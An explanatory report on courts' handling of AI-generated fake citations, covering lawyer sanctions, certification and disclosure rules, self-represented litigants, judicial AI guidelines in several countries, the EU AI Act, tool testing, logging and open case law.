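The lawyer admitted the errors promptly and had a clean 40-year record. The court still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, and sent its opinion to the Kentucky bar and the circuit's chief judge for possible discipline. It cited the tests by Magesh and colleagues and held that lawyers have to understand how a tool can go wrong, even when a trusted legal publisher sells it. It also faulted him for leaving supervision of the AI draft to staff. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

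In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a dispute over unpaid legal fees heard in the Northern District of Mississippi, lawyers on both sides cited fake cases. The court found six in total. On each side, a lawyer from another state had drafted the documents with AI, and a Mississippi lawyer had allowed their signature to be added without checking the citations. Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and reported them to their state bars.

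| Lawyer | What the judge found | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter for Withers | Bad faith. She used an AI drafting program for several filings and checked none of the authorities. | $2,500, a two-year ban from the district's courts and a course on AI ethics |
| Drafter for the city | Bad faith. She ignored her own firm's rule on checking AI output and used software that she knew was not designed for Mississippi law. | $3,500 and a two-year ban from the district's courts |
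| The two Mississippi lawyers | Negligence | $1,000 each |

The Mississippi lawyers did not use AI or know that their colleagues had. In New York they might have escaped Rule 11 sanctions, because the judge had raised the matter herself and found no bad faith on their part. But courts in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, judge lawyers by whether they acted reasonably when they signed. Because of the penalties, both sides lost their lawyers, the judge cancelled the March trial, and Withers faced dismissal unless he found a new lawyer or chose to represent himself by 7 August.

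The drafter for the city argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases she cited were not. Aycock refused to give her credit for this, quoting another judge who had called such accuracy a "stroke of pure luck". A lighter penalty would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip checking their citations.

The English High Court treated a similar point differently in [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin). A senior Crown prosecutor had recorded the reasons for continuing to prosecute a child for an offence allegedly committed at age 11. The record cited *R v J*, a 2024 case that does not exist, three times. The prosecutor later said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 decision, but the child's lawyers argued that the principles in the record were not in that case either. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome,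 because the child's lawyers had not shown that any of the principles was wrong in law. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, notes that the court did not explain how the citation got into the record or indicate any action over it.

The two rulings are compatible because Aycock was deciding whether lawyers had done their job, while the High Court was deciding whether a prosecution could continue. The prosecutor's record also explained a decision, rather than presenting an argument to a court. Even so, the High Court could have considered her conduct separately, and Sharp's judgment suggests that false citations normally deserve at least that scrutiny.

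It was the second such embarrassment for the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) in four months. The CPS had accepted in an extradition appeal decided in July that generative AI was the likely source of fictitious authorities, according to Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026). Legal Futures reports that managers then reviewed 78 of that lawyer's other cases and found nothing similar.

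Fines have not risen steadily since *Mata*, and neither drafter in *Withers* had to pay as much as $5,000, but some penalties are now much heavier. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, decided in March 2026, two Tennessee lawyers had used more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* (2026). They also disputed the clerk's authority to question them about it. They must pay their opponents' legal fees for three appeals, which Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* describes as part of the heaviest sanctions its authors had seen for AI errors. In June, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports. These cases made the news partly because the penalties were severe, so they are a poor guide to typical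 penalties.

Honesty after the error affects the penalty in most of these decisions. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian* (Elrod, 2026) that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. It also said that ignorance of AI's risks is not an excuse.

### Certifying accuracy or disclosing AI use

Until June 2026, several of Florida's judicial circuits had their own orders requiring filers to disclose AI use and certify that their filings were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) replaced them with one statewide rule. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Courts can punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer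 a chance to respond. A separate order bars local courts from imposing their own disclosure or certification requirements. One circuit withdrew its AI order four days later (Chase, *Admin Order 26-24*, 2026).

New York's new rule, Part 161, requires lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand what the tool can and cannot do, and to make sure that their submissions are accurate and free of fictitious authorities, according to the NY Daily Record (2026). Florida's rule covers only verification.

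Florida's version has a practical advantage because a court can apply it without finding out whether anyone used AI. The first judge in *Ayinde* could not determine this, and the court in *R v J* did not say. The rule also covers a lawyer who copies a fake case from someone else's brief.

But its wording leaves two questions open. Signers vouch only to the best of their knowledge that a document has "good grounds", but the new clause on citations has no such limit, so an honest typing error could breach it. It is also unclear whether "accurately cited" covers only a case's name, numbers and quotations, or its holding as well. On the narrower reading, the false quotations in *Farris* would breach the clause, but the brief's claim about *Washington* might not.

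There is also a reasonable case for mandatory disclosure. Judges and opponents can't check everything, and disclosure could help them decide what to check. The requirement might also remind lawyers to check their citations. Disclosure would also show what share of filings people write with AI, which nobody has measured.

But disclosure identifies risky filings only while AI use is fairly uncommon. If nine in ten filings carried the notice, and all fake cases appeared in those filings, a filing with the notice would be only 11% more likely than the average filing to contain a fake case. Lawyers may also be unsure what counts as using AI, since legal databases now have it built in. The people who most need watching may give false answers, and some will do so innocently. The Mississippi lawyers in *Withers* would have reported no AI use because they knew of none. Judges might also read an honest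 filer's arguments less charitably after seeing the notice.

On balance, certification is the better rule for individual filings, because false citations cause the harm, not the software. Courts could still collect the missing statistics through an anonymous question in the filing system, with the answers hidden from the judge. Disclosure to clients is a separate matter. The Sixth Circuit lists it among the steps a lawyer should consider, and clients who pay by the hour have an obvious interest in it.

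### Whether sanctions deter

The number of known cases has kept rising. More than half of the matters in Charlotin's database by October 2026 were from that year, and Lee (2026) counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by the end of that month in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. This does not show that sanctions fail, because AI use and detection may have grown even faster, and there might have been many more cases without sanctions.

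Individual stories are also weaker evidence than they seem. Withers's drafter apologised at the hearing in January 2026, then filed documents with made-up cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court two months later. No court had sanctioned her for misusing AI until the bankruptcy court did so in April. Her case suggests that getting caught and apologising does not always prevent a repeat, but it does not show whether fines or bans would.

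Aycock had already sanctioned another Mississippi lawyer more than $20,000 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). The lawyers in *Withers* had filed their fake cases before then, so that sanction could not have deterred them. But *Mata* was two years old when they filed, and the drafter for the city had attended several courses that covered AI.

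Larger fines might not help much because, by a rough calculation, checking citations already costs lawyers less than skipping the check. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and confirming that 15 cases exist takes 15 minutes, the check costs $75. If the model puts a fake case in 17% of such filings, half of those are caught, and the fine is $2,500, skipping the check costs $212 on average. Lawyers who skip it are therefore probably underestimating the risk, and training or a reminder at the moment of filing may help more.

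If a model includes a fake case in 1% of filings, skipping the check costs an average of $12.50 in fines, and the fine would have to reach $15,000 before checking paid for itself. This calculation leaves out damage to a lawyer's reputation and career, which may matter more than the fine. Still, it suggests that lawyers will have less reason to check as the tools improve, even though a fake case would do just as much harm.

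To find out whether sanctions work, researchers could check every citation in random samples of filings, instead of waiting for judges to notice errors. Software could do most of the checking. Florida's circuits adopted their AI orders at different times, so old filings would show whether fake cases became rarer in circuits with an order than in those without one. If 1% of filings contain a fake case, researchers would need about 4,700 filings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 0.5%.

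Researchers could also follow lawyers after a sanction. According to *It is certainly no longer so* (2026), Aycock ordered the partners of one firm to audit every substantive filing that an associate had made in her career. If courts published the results of such audits, researchers could see how many fake cases had gone unnoticed.

### Litigants without lawyers

Self-represented litigants are responsible for most of the known American cases of AI errors in court filings. They gain the most from AI of anyone in court, because they often have no other help, but they are also the least able to check its output. They may have no access to Westlaw, and without legal training, they may not see that a real decision doesn't support the claim, even if they read it.

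Rule 11 partly allows for this, because it requires only an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances. Federal courts in Texas and Mississippi consider a person's legal training and finances, among other factors, when choosing a penalty. Florida's clause on citations makes no such allowance, though judges can decide not to punish a breach. New York requires a tenant using a free chatbot to understand the tool's limitations, just as it requires a law firm to.

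Penalties also affect people differently. A court can suspend a lawyer, but the main options against a self-represented litigant are costs and dismissal, and someone who cites a fake case while fighting an eviction could lose their home over it. Aycock's reason for ignoring whether the law was otherwise right was that lawyers should not gamble on their own confidence. That reason applies much less to people without legal training. If a Crown prosecutor's fake case did not matter because it left the outcome unchanged, a court should be slow to dismiss a tenant's claim over the same mistake.

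Courts still can't ignore these errors, because the other side has to spend time or money exposing them and may not have a lawyer either. A fair approach would be to disregard the fake authority, explain the problem, allow a correction, and save penalties for people who do it again or lie about it. Rule 11 gives people 21 days to withdraw a document when their opponent complains, which could serve as a model.

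Courts could also catch many of these errors before a judge sees them. When someone uploads a document, the filing system could look up each case and list any it can't find. It should ask for a copy of those cases rather than reject the filing, because free databases lack many real cases. This check would not detect when a filer has misread a real case, so litigants would still need someone, such as a court help desk or a legal aid lawyer, to explain what the case means.

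## Rules for judges, courts and the systems they buy

Most rules on judges' use of AI are guidance with no penalty attached, so a judge who signs a ruling that cites a fake case mainly risks a reversal on appeal, whereas a lawyer who cites one in a filing can lose money or the right to practise. Until recently, many courts had no guidance at all. UNESCO's draft *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of people who work in justice systems, in which 44% already used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided AI training.

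### What non-delegation forbids

Nearly all the rules since then start from non-delegation, the principle that a judge may not delegate judging to a machine. Quebec's courts adopted a strict version on 31 August 2026. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which all four levels of court in the province share, bars judges from delegating any part of the decision to generative AI, however sophisticated.

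Under a formal reading of the principle, a judge need only sign the ruling and take responsibility for it. A substantive reading also requires the judge to make the choices that determine the result and the reasons. The formal reading forbids very little, because even a judge who signs a draft without reading it complies.

The substantive reading needs some limit, because judges have always given work to other people. American law clerks write many first drafts of opinions, and few people object as long as the judge decides the case. A practical test is whether the judge knows enough about the case from other sources to recognise and reject a wrong output. Under this test, relying on a summary of the trial record is delegation unless the judge has also read the record and so can reject a bad summary.

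Letting a machine decide cases on its own would breach the non-delegation principle even if every decision were correct. Complying with the principle doesn't ensure correct decisions, because the judge can still be wrong.

### Four hard examples

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has issued two documents for judges in England and Wales to follow. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers everyday use. *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (9 October 2026) sets conditions for adopting new tools. The table compares them with the Quebec guidelines, which are formally recommendations.

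| Task | Quebec | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Translating or polishing a draft judgment | No, though AI may translate or correct other texts the judge has written | No specific rule |
| Summarising evidence | Only a strictly descriptive summary, checked against the source | Yes, but the judge must read the underlying documents |
| Writing reasons for an outcome the judge has chosen | No | AI may not displace judicial reasoning, and the guidance advises against legal analysis by chatbot |
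| Suggesting the outcome | No | AI may not determine the outcome, but there is no specific rule on suggestions |

Later courts will interpret the wording of a translated ruling, even though translation seems the task least like judging. If a French ruling states that a landlord "doit" (must) repair a stair and the English version has "may", the error could change the law for English readers. A judge who reads both languages can catch this error, and so can use AI to translate without delegating judgment to it. If the judge reads only one of the languages, a human translator has to check the translation.

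Quebec's ban on translating draft judgments probably has more to do with secrecy. The guidelines separately tell judges not to give draft judgments to any AI tool, and note that the courts have no approved, secure one. English judges have an approved, secure tool, which Birss uses to check his finished judgments. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that he hinted that having it write rulings from scratch would go too far. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) explains that judges can refuse the tool's suggestions when it helps them anonymise a judgment.

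In Quebec, AI may help with the "descriptive selection" in a summary (reporting who said what and in what order), but only the judge may do the "normative selection" (deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible). This distinction is difficult to apply to a summary that is short enough to be useful. Suppose a witness to a car accident mentions in passing that the road was wet. A summary that kept every such remark would be nearly as long as the transcript. A shorter one has to drop some of them, and deciding whether to keep the remark about the wet road means deciding whether it is relevant to who was at fault.

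The English rule avoids this problem by making judges read the documents anyway. This loses much of the time a summary would save, although the summary can still help a judge find a passage again. Quebec's other conditions restrict the use of AI even more, because judges may not submit their notes on a pending case or any identifiable information. According to an optional checklist at the end of the guidelines, very little material from a case under deliberation falls outside the protected categories.

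A judge who chooses the outcome and has a machine write the reasons, as in the Shenzhen court, still decides the case. Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted a version of this argument in its 2024 judgment T-323. A judge had quoted ChatGPT in a ruling that exempted an autistic child from medical fees. The court found no breach of due process because the judge had reached and justified the decision before using ChatGPT. Colombia's judicial council has since worked with UNESCO on guidelines for judges, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C* lists in its comparison of foreign rules.

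In an appeals court, the written reasons become precedent, and a judge who can't write a convincing opinion sometimes changes the result. An LLM will almost always produce something that reads well, so a judge who leaves the writing to it loses this sign that the result may be wrong. Quebec's ban is therefore easy to defend for decisions that bind other courts, but it protects much less for an unopposed request to extend a deadline, which needs only two sentences of reasons.

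The case for caution is clearest when an AI tool suggests an outcome, and the English documents leave a gap here. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the position statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing the judge's assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. A suggestion that the judge is free to reject does not determine the outcome, but it may still anchor the judge. Quebec's guidelines rule out this use, but the checklist contains a useful remedy, which is that judges should form and record their own analysis before consulting a tool. A judge who has already written down a provisional result can treat the model's answer as a second opinion. With the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, by contrast, the human starts from the machine's draft.

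### The American guidance and other systems

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025. It never published the text, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) summarised it in a letter to Senator Grassley. The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions", including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users should independently verify everything AI generates and consider whether to disclose its use, and courts should consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools.

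The letter does not specify whether drafting reasons is a core function, the question on which other legal systems differ most. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, so courts may well answer it differently. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, some judges who leave much of their work to clerks probably will not carry out the checks.

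No permanent policy has replaced the interim one. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a September Reuters report, the task force behind the interim policy has 24 members. It has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, and it expects to present more within a year.

Three federal appeals courts use AI to check whether tens of thousands of filings meet formal requirements. The clerk's office then tells people what to correct, so the software does not reject anyone's appeal. The Ninth Circuit, where people without lawyers brought 49% of appeals last year, also uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. Even in this clerical work, a missed "not" could reverse what someone is claiming, so judges still need access to the original page.

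UNESCO published its final guidelines, which contain fifteen principles, in December 2025, according to Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025). CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as keeping human judgement at the centre of decisions and as a reference point for national and local rules. Such general principles suit a document meant for every legal system, but they leave each country to resolve difficult cases.

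Brazil is among the more permissive countries. Resolution 615 of 2025, from its National Council of Justice, allows AI to draft supporting text for a ruling, even on the merits, if the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. The resolution classes this use as low risk. It classes systems that reach their own conclusions about how the law applies to a set of facts as high risk, but courts may still use them with regular audits and continuous monitoring.

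The High Court of Kerala, in India, took nearly the opposite position in its July 2025 policy for the district courts, which bars judges and staff from using AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment. They may use only approved tools, and those who break the rules risk disciplinary action.

None of these court systems lets AI decide a contested case alone. Their rules on drafting differ, probably partly because of caseload size. Brazil's courts have tens of millions of pending cases, many of them repetitive. But India's courts are also badly overloaded, so Kerala's rule reflects a choice about which risk is worse.

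### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike most guidance for judges. It regulates AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and the law, and to apply the law to a set of facts. Similar uses in arbitration and mediation also count as high-risk when the result has legal effects for the parties. A research tool sold only to law firms falls outside this category, even if it makes the same mistakes as a tool used by courts.

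The Act's preamble excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments or handling communication between staff. Article 6 also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because it does one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's earlier assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
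4. It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Systems that profile individuals don't qualify for these exemptions. Checking a finished judgment for inconsistencies and translating the documents in a file probably do qualify. Suggesting the outcome clearly does not. Summaries of evidence are harder to classify because they are preparatory work but can also affect the result. Legal research is uncertain too. Annex III joins research, interpretation and application with "and", so a vendor could argue that it doesn't cover a tool that only finds cases.

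The EU AI Act regulates systems according to their intended purpose, which makes it hard to apply to general chatbots. When a judge asks a chatbot to interpret a statute, the provider may never have offered it for that use. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Read literally, this could require a court to produce technical documentation for a model whose inner workings it has never seen. It is safer for a court to buy a product intended for courts, or not to use AI for that task.

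The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, build in automatic logging and state its accuracy in the instructions. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output. The court must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. It must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. They can then ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. It is easier to explain that role honestly than to explain how the model reached its answer.

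One weakness is that providers of court systems assess their own compliance, without approval from an outside body. Another is that the duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, have been delayed until 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made this change and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

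Systems already on the market by then also get a grace period. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new regulation clarifies the scope of this period. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it lasts until a system's design changes significantly, but ends no later than 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. European courts that buy a tool now must therefore write any protection they want into the contract.

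### Testing before purchase

A court that relies on a vendor's own claims may end up with a product like the one LexisNexis advertised as free of hallucinated citations. To avoid this, the English judiciary runs pilots first. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that these have tested how reliable the tools are and how much human checking they need. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess every new product or use. Approved tools must keep their data in the UK and have web access switched off, which protects confidential files but also prevents the tools from looking up cases online.

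The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes the court's own trial, in which 22 volunteer judges used nine specialised assistants for 98 days. The assistants could revise and translate text, find provisions in the codes and correct citations, but could not draft judgments or interpret the law. The judges used them in 893 sessions, more than half of them with the writing assistant.

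The court also put 90 invented questions to the assistants. The writing and translation tools scored 9.3 to 9.8 out of 10, and the legal research tools 7.8 to 9.0. The citation tool produced a hallucination. Partway through, an update from Microsoft changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to test everything again. A contract should therefore require the vendor to announce each update and let the court test it before it goes live.

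The pilot was a good start, but 90 questions across nine tools is a small test. Even a tool that answered all 90 correctly could have a true error rate of about 3%. The average scores also don't show how serious the mistakes were. An average of 9 out of 10 could mean that every answer had a small flaw, or that nine answers were perfect and one was worthless. None of the 19 judges who answered the final survey reported that AI had influenced a decision, but people often don't notice such influence.

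A tool would have to answer about 300 test questions without an error for a court to show, with 95% confidence, that it errs less than 1% of the time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that each question takes half an hour to an hour of expert time, so building that test would take 150 to 300 hours and, at $300 an hour, cost $45,000 to $90,000. That is a lot for one courthouse but very little for a national court system, which could reuse the questions for every product and update.

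Testing also gives power to whoever runs it. The Quebec assistants ran in the Ministry of Justice's computer environment, and governments are parties to many of the cases that judges decide. The court now wants its own technical staff, partly for this reason. In Britain, Levitt (*Courts*, 2025) told Parliament on the government's behalf that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies. Vendors are another source of pressure. The U.S. Senate bill *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026) would create a task force on the subject, whose 11 members from outside the federal government could not work for or take money from companies that sell AI.

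Judges have little reason to object that a list of approved tools interferes with how they work if judges run the approval process and nobody has to use the tools. They would have a much stronger objection if a ministry chose one product and then cut the budget for law clerks.

### Publishing error rates by type

A court can't work out how much checking a tool needs from a single accuracy figure. Suppose two tools each get 50 citations in 1,000 wrong, but one invents cases and the other misreads real ones. If staff catch 95% of the invented cases with a database search but only half of the misreadings, two or three of the first tool's errors get through, compared with 25 of the second's. A court should therefore know how often a tool fabricates authorities, misstates holdings, relies on overruled cases and changes its answer when someone rewords the question. It should also know how often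 the tool refuses to answer, since a vendor can reduce all the other rates by making the tool refuse more often.

The EU AI Act will require providers to state their tools' accuracy in the instructions, but this informs the buyer rather than the public. In Britain, Sargeant found that few court tools had a public evaluation, which suggests that voluntary publication is not working well.

Publishing the figures takes little work once someone has run the tests. Keeping the questions secret is harder, but developers could otherwise train their models on them. Secrecy would mean outsiders have to trust the tester, though an independent auditor could see the questions in confidence. Tests based on closed cases may also contain private information about the parties, so courts should run them on their own systems or change the identifying facts. Publishing rates for each judge would be a mistake,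 because it could put pressure on individual judges and each judge would usually have too few cases for the rates to show anything.

### Logging AI use in chambers

After the faulty rulings in New Jersey and Mississippi, the public learned what had happened only because the judges answered a senator's questions. A log of AI use would have let the courts find out for themselves. If a court discovered a fault in a tool, staff could also use the log to identify every ruling that might contain the same mistake.

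Writing about the lessons for South African courts, the law firm Deneys recommends audit trails, clear rules on acceptable use and mandatory fact-checking. Kerala already requires courts to record each use of AI, including the tool and how a person verified the output. In Brazil, courts' internal systems must automatically record when a judge uses generative AI to help draft a ruling. Automatic logging costs little and is more dependable than asking busy clerks to fill in a form, but it misses anyone who uses a private account on a phone.

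The strongest objection is that judges might avoid asking a chatbot honest questions if court leaders or a ministry could read them. Those questions can reveal tentative views, doubts about a witness or a result the judge later rejected. The Superior Court of Québec kept its judges' chatbot conversations private from its own leadership and the ministry.

Courts can meet most of this objection by keeping two separate records. The ordinary log would contain the case number, date, tool, version and type of task. The conversation with the tool would stay sealed under the judge's control, and only a judicial body investigating a serious error could order its release. Courts should keep both until the time for appeals has passed. The Fifth Circuit ruled on the Mississippi case 15 months after the first faulty order, so a court that kept logs only for the EU's six-month minimum could have deleted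 the relevant ones by then.

### Telling the parties

The English guidance does not generally require judges to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. In Brazil, judges can choose whether to mention AI in the ruling, but the internal record is compulsory. The American guidance recommends that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom. The EU rule on informing people will be the strictest of these when it takes effect, but it covers only high-risk systems.

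Disclosure by judges is more useful than disclosure by lawyers, because a ruling takes effect before the parties can check it, and the losing side may have only a few weeks to decide whether to appeal. The Quebec guidelines advise judges against using AI to find outside information that could affect the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it.

Judges can fairly object that they don't disclose their clerks' memos either, and that a notice on every ruling would invite pointless appeals. A narrower rule would avoid most of these appeals. If AI produced facts, legal authorities or arguments that the parties had not raised, the judge should show them the material before ruling. If AI drafted part of the reasons, the judge should say so in the ruling. Judges would not need to disclose using it to correct spelling. The main drawback is delay, since the parties need time to respond,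 but a judge who relied on a new case found without AI would often have to give them that time anyway.

### Free access to case law

All these measures work better if people can look up the law. Liu and colleagues recommend public access to legal data, along with automated checking tools and guidance on AI for people without lawyers. Open access would fill the gaps in legal data that hamper citation checks, whereas penalties come only after an error and courts apply them unevenly.

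Open case law would also make the other proposals easier to carry out. A court or university could test a tool without negotiating access to a commercial database, and anyone could repeat the test. The collection would have to be nearly complete, because gaps make real citations seem fabricated, as they did in Ovcharov's experiment.

A useful US service would need state as well as federal decisions, official page numbers and some indication of whether each case is still good law. The federal part should be the least expensive, because PACER already provides free access to documents that judges label as opinions. Collecting older state decisions would cost more, and tracking how later courts treat each case takes continuing work by editors or well-tested software. In Canada, lawyers fund such a service through their professional bodies. Commercial publishers would lose some business, but they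 could still sell analysis and better search tools.

Privacy is the most serious objection to letting people download judgments in bulk. Divorce, asylum and medical cases contain details that used to be hard to find even when the judgment was public. Anonymisation helps, but a missed detail can identify someone permanently once copies have spread. Courts could hold back the most sensitive judgments from bulk download while letting anyone check that a citation is real.

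Judges also have a stake in open data, because it lets people compare their decisions. In 2019, France made it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional conduct. The law addresses a real risk that litigants will try to choose their judge or put pressure on one. But it also blocks research into whether a judge treats similar people alike, including whether the judge's rulings changed after the court bought an AI tool. Giving approved researchers codes in place of judges' names would protect judges while allowing more of this research.
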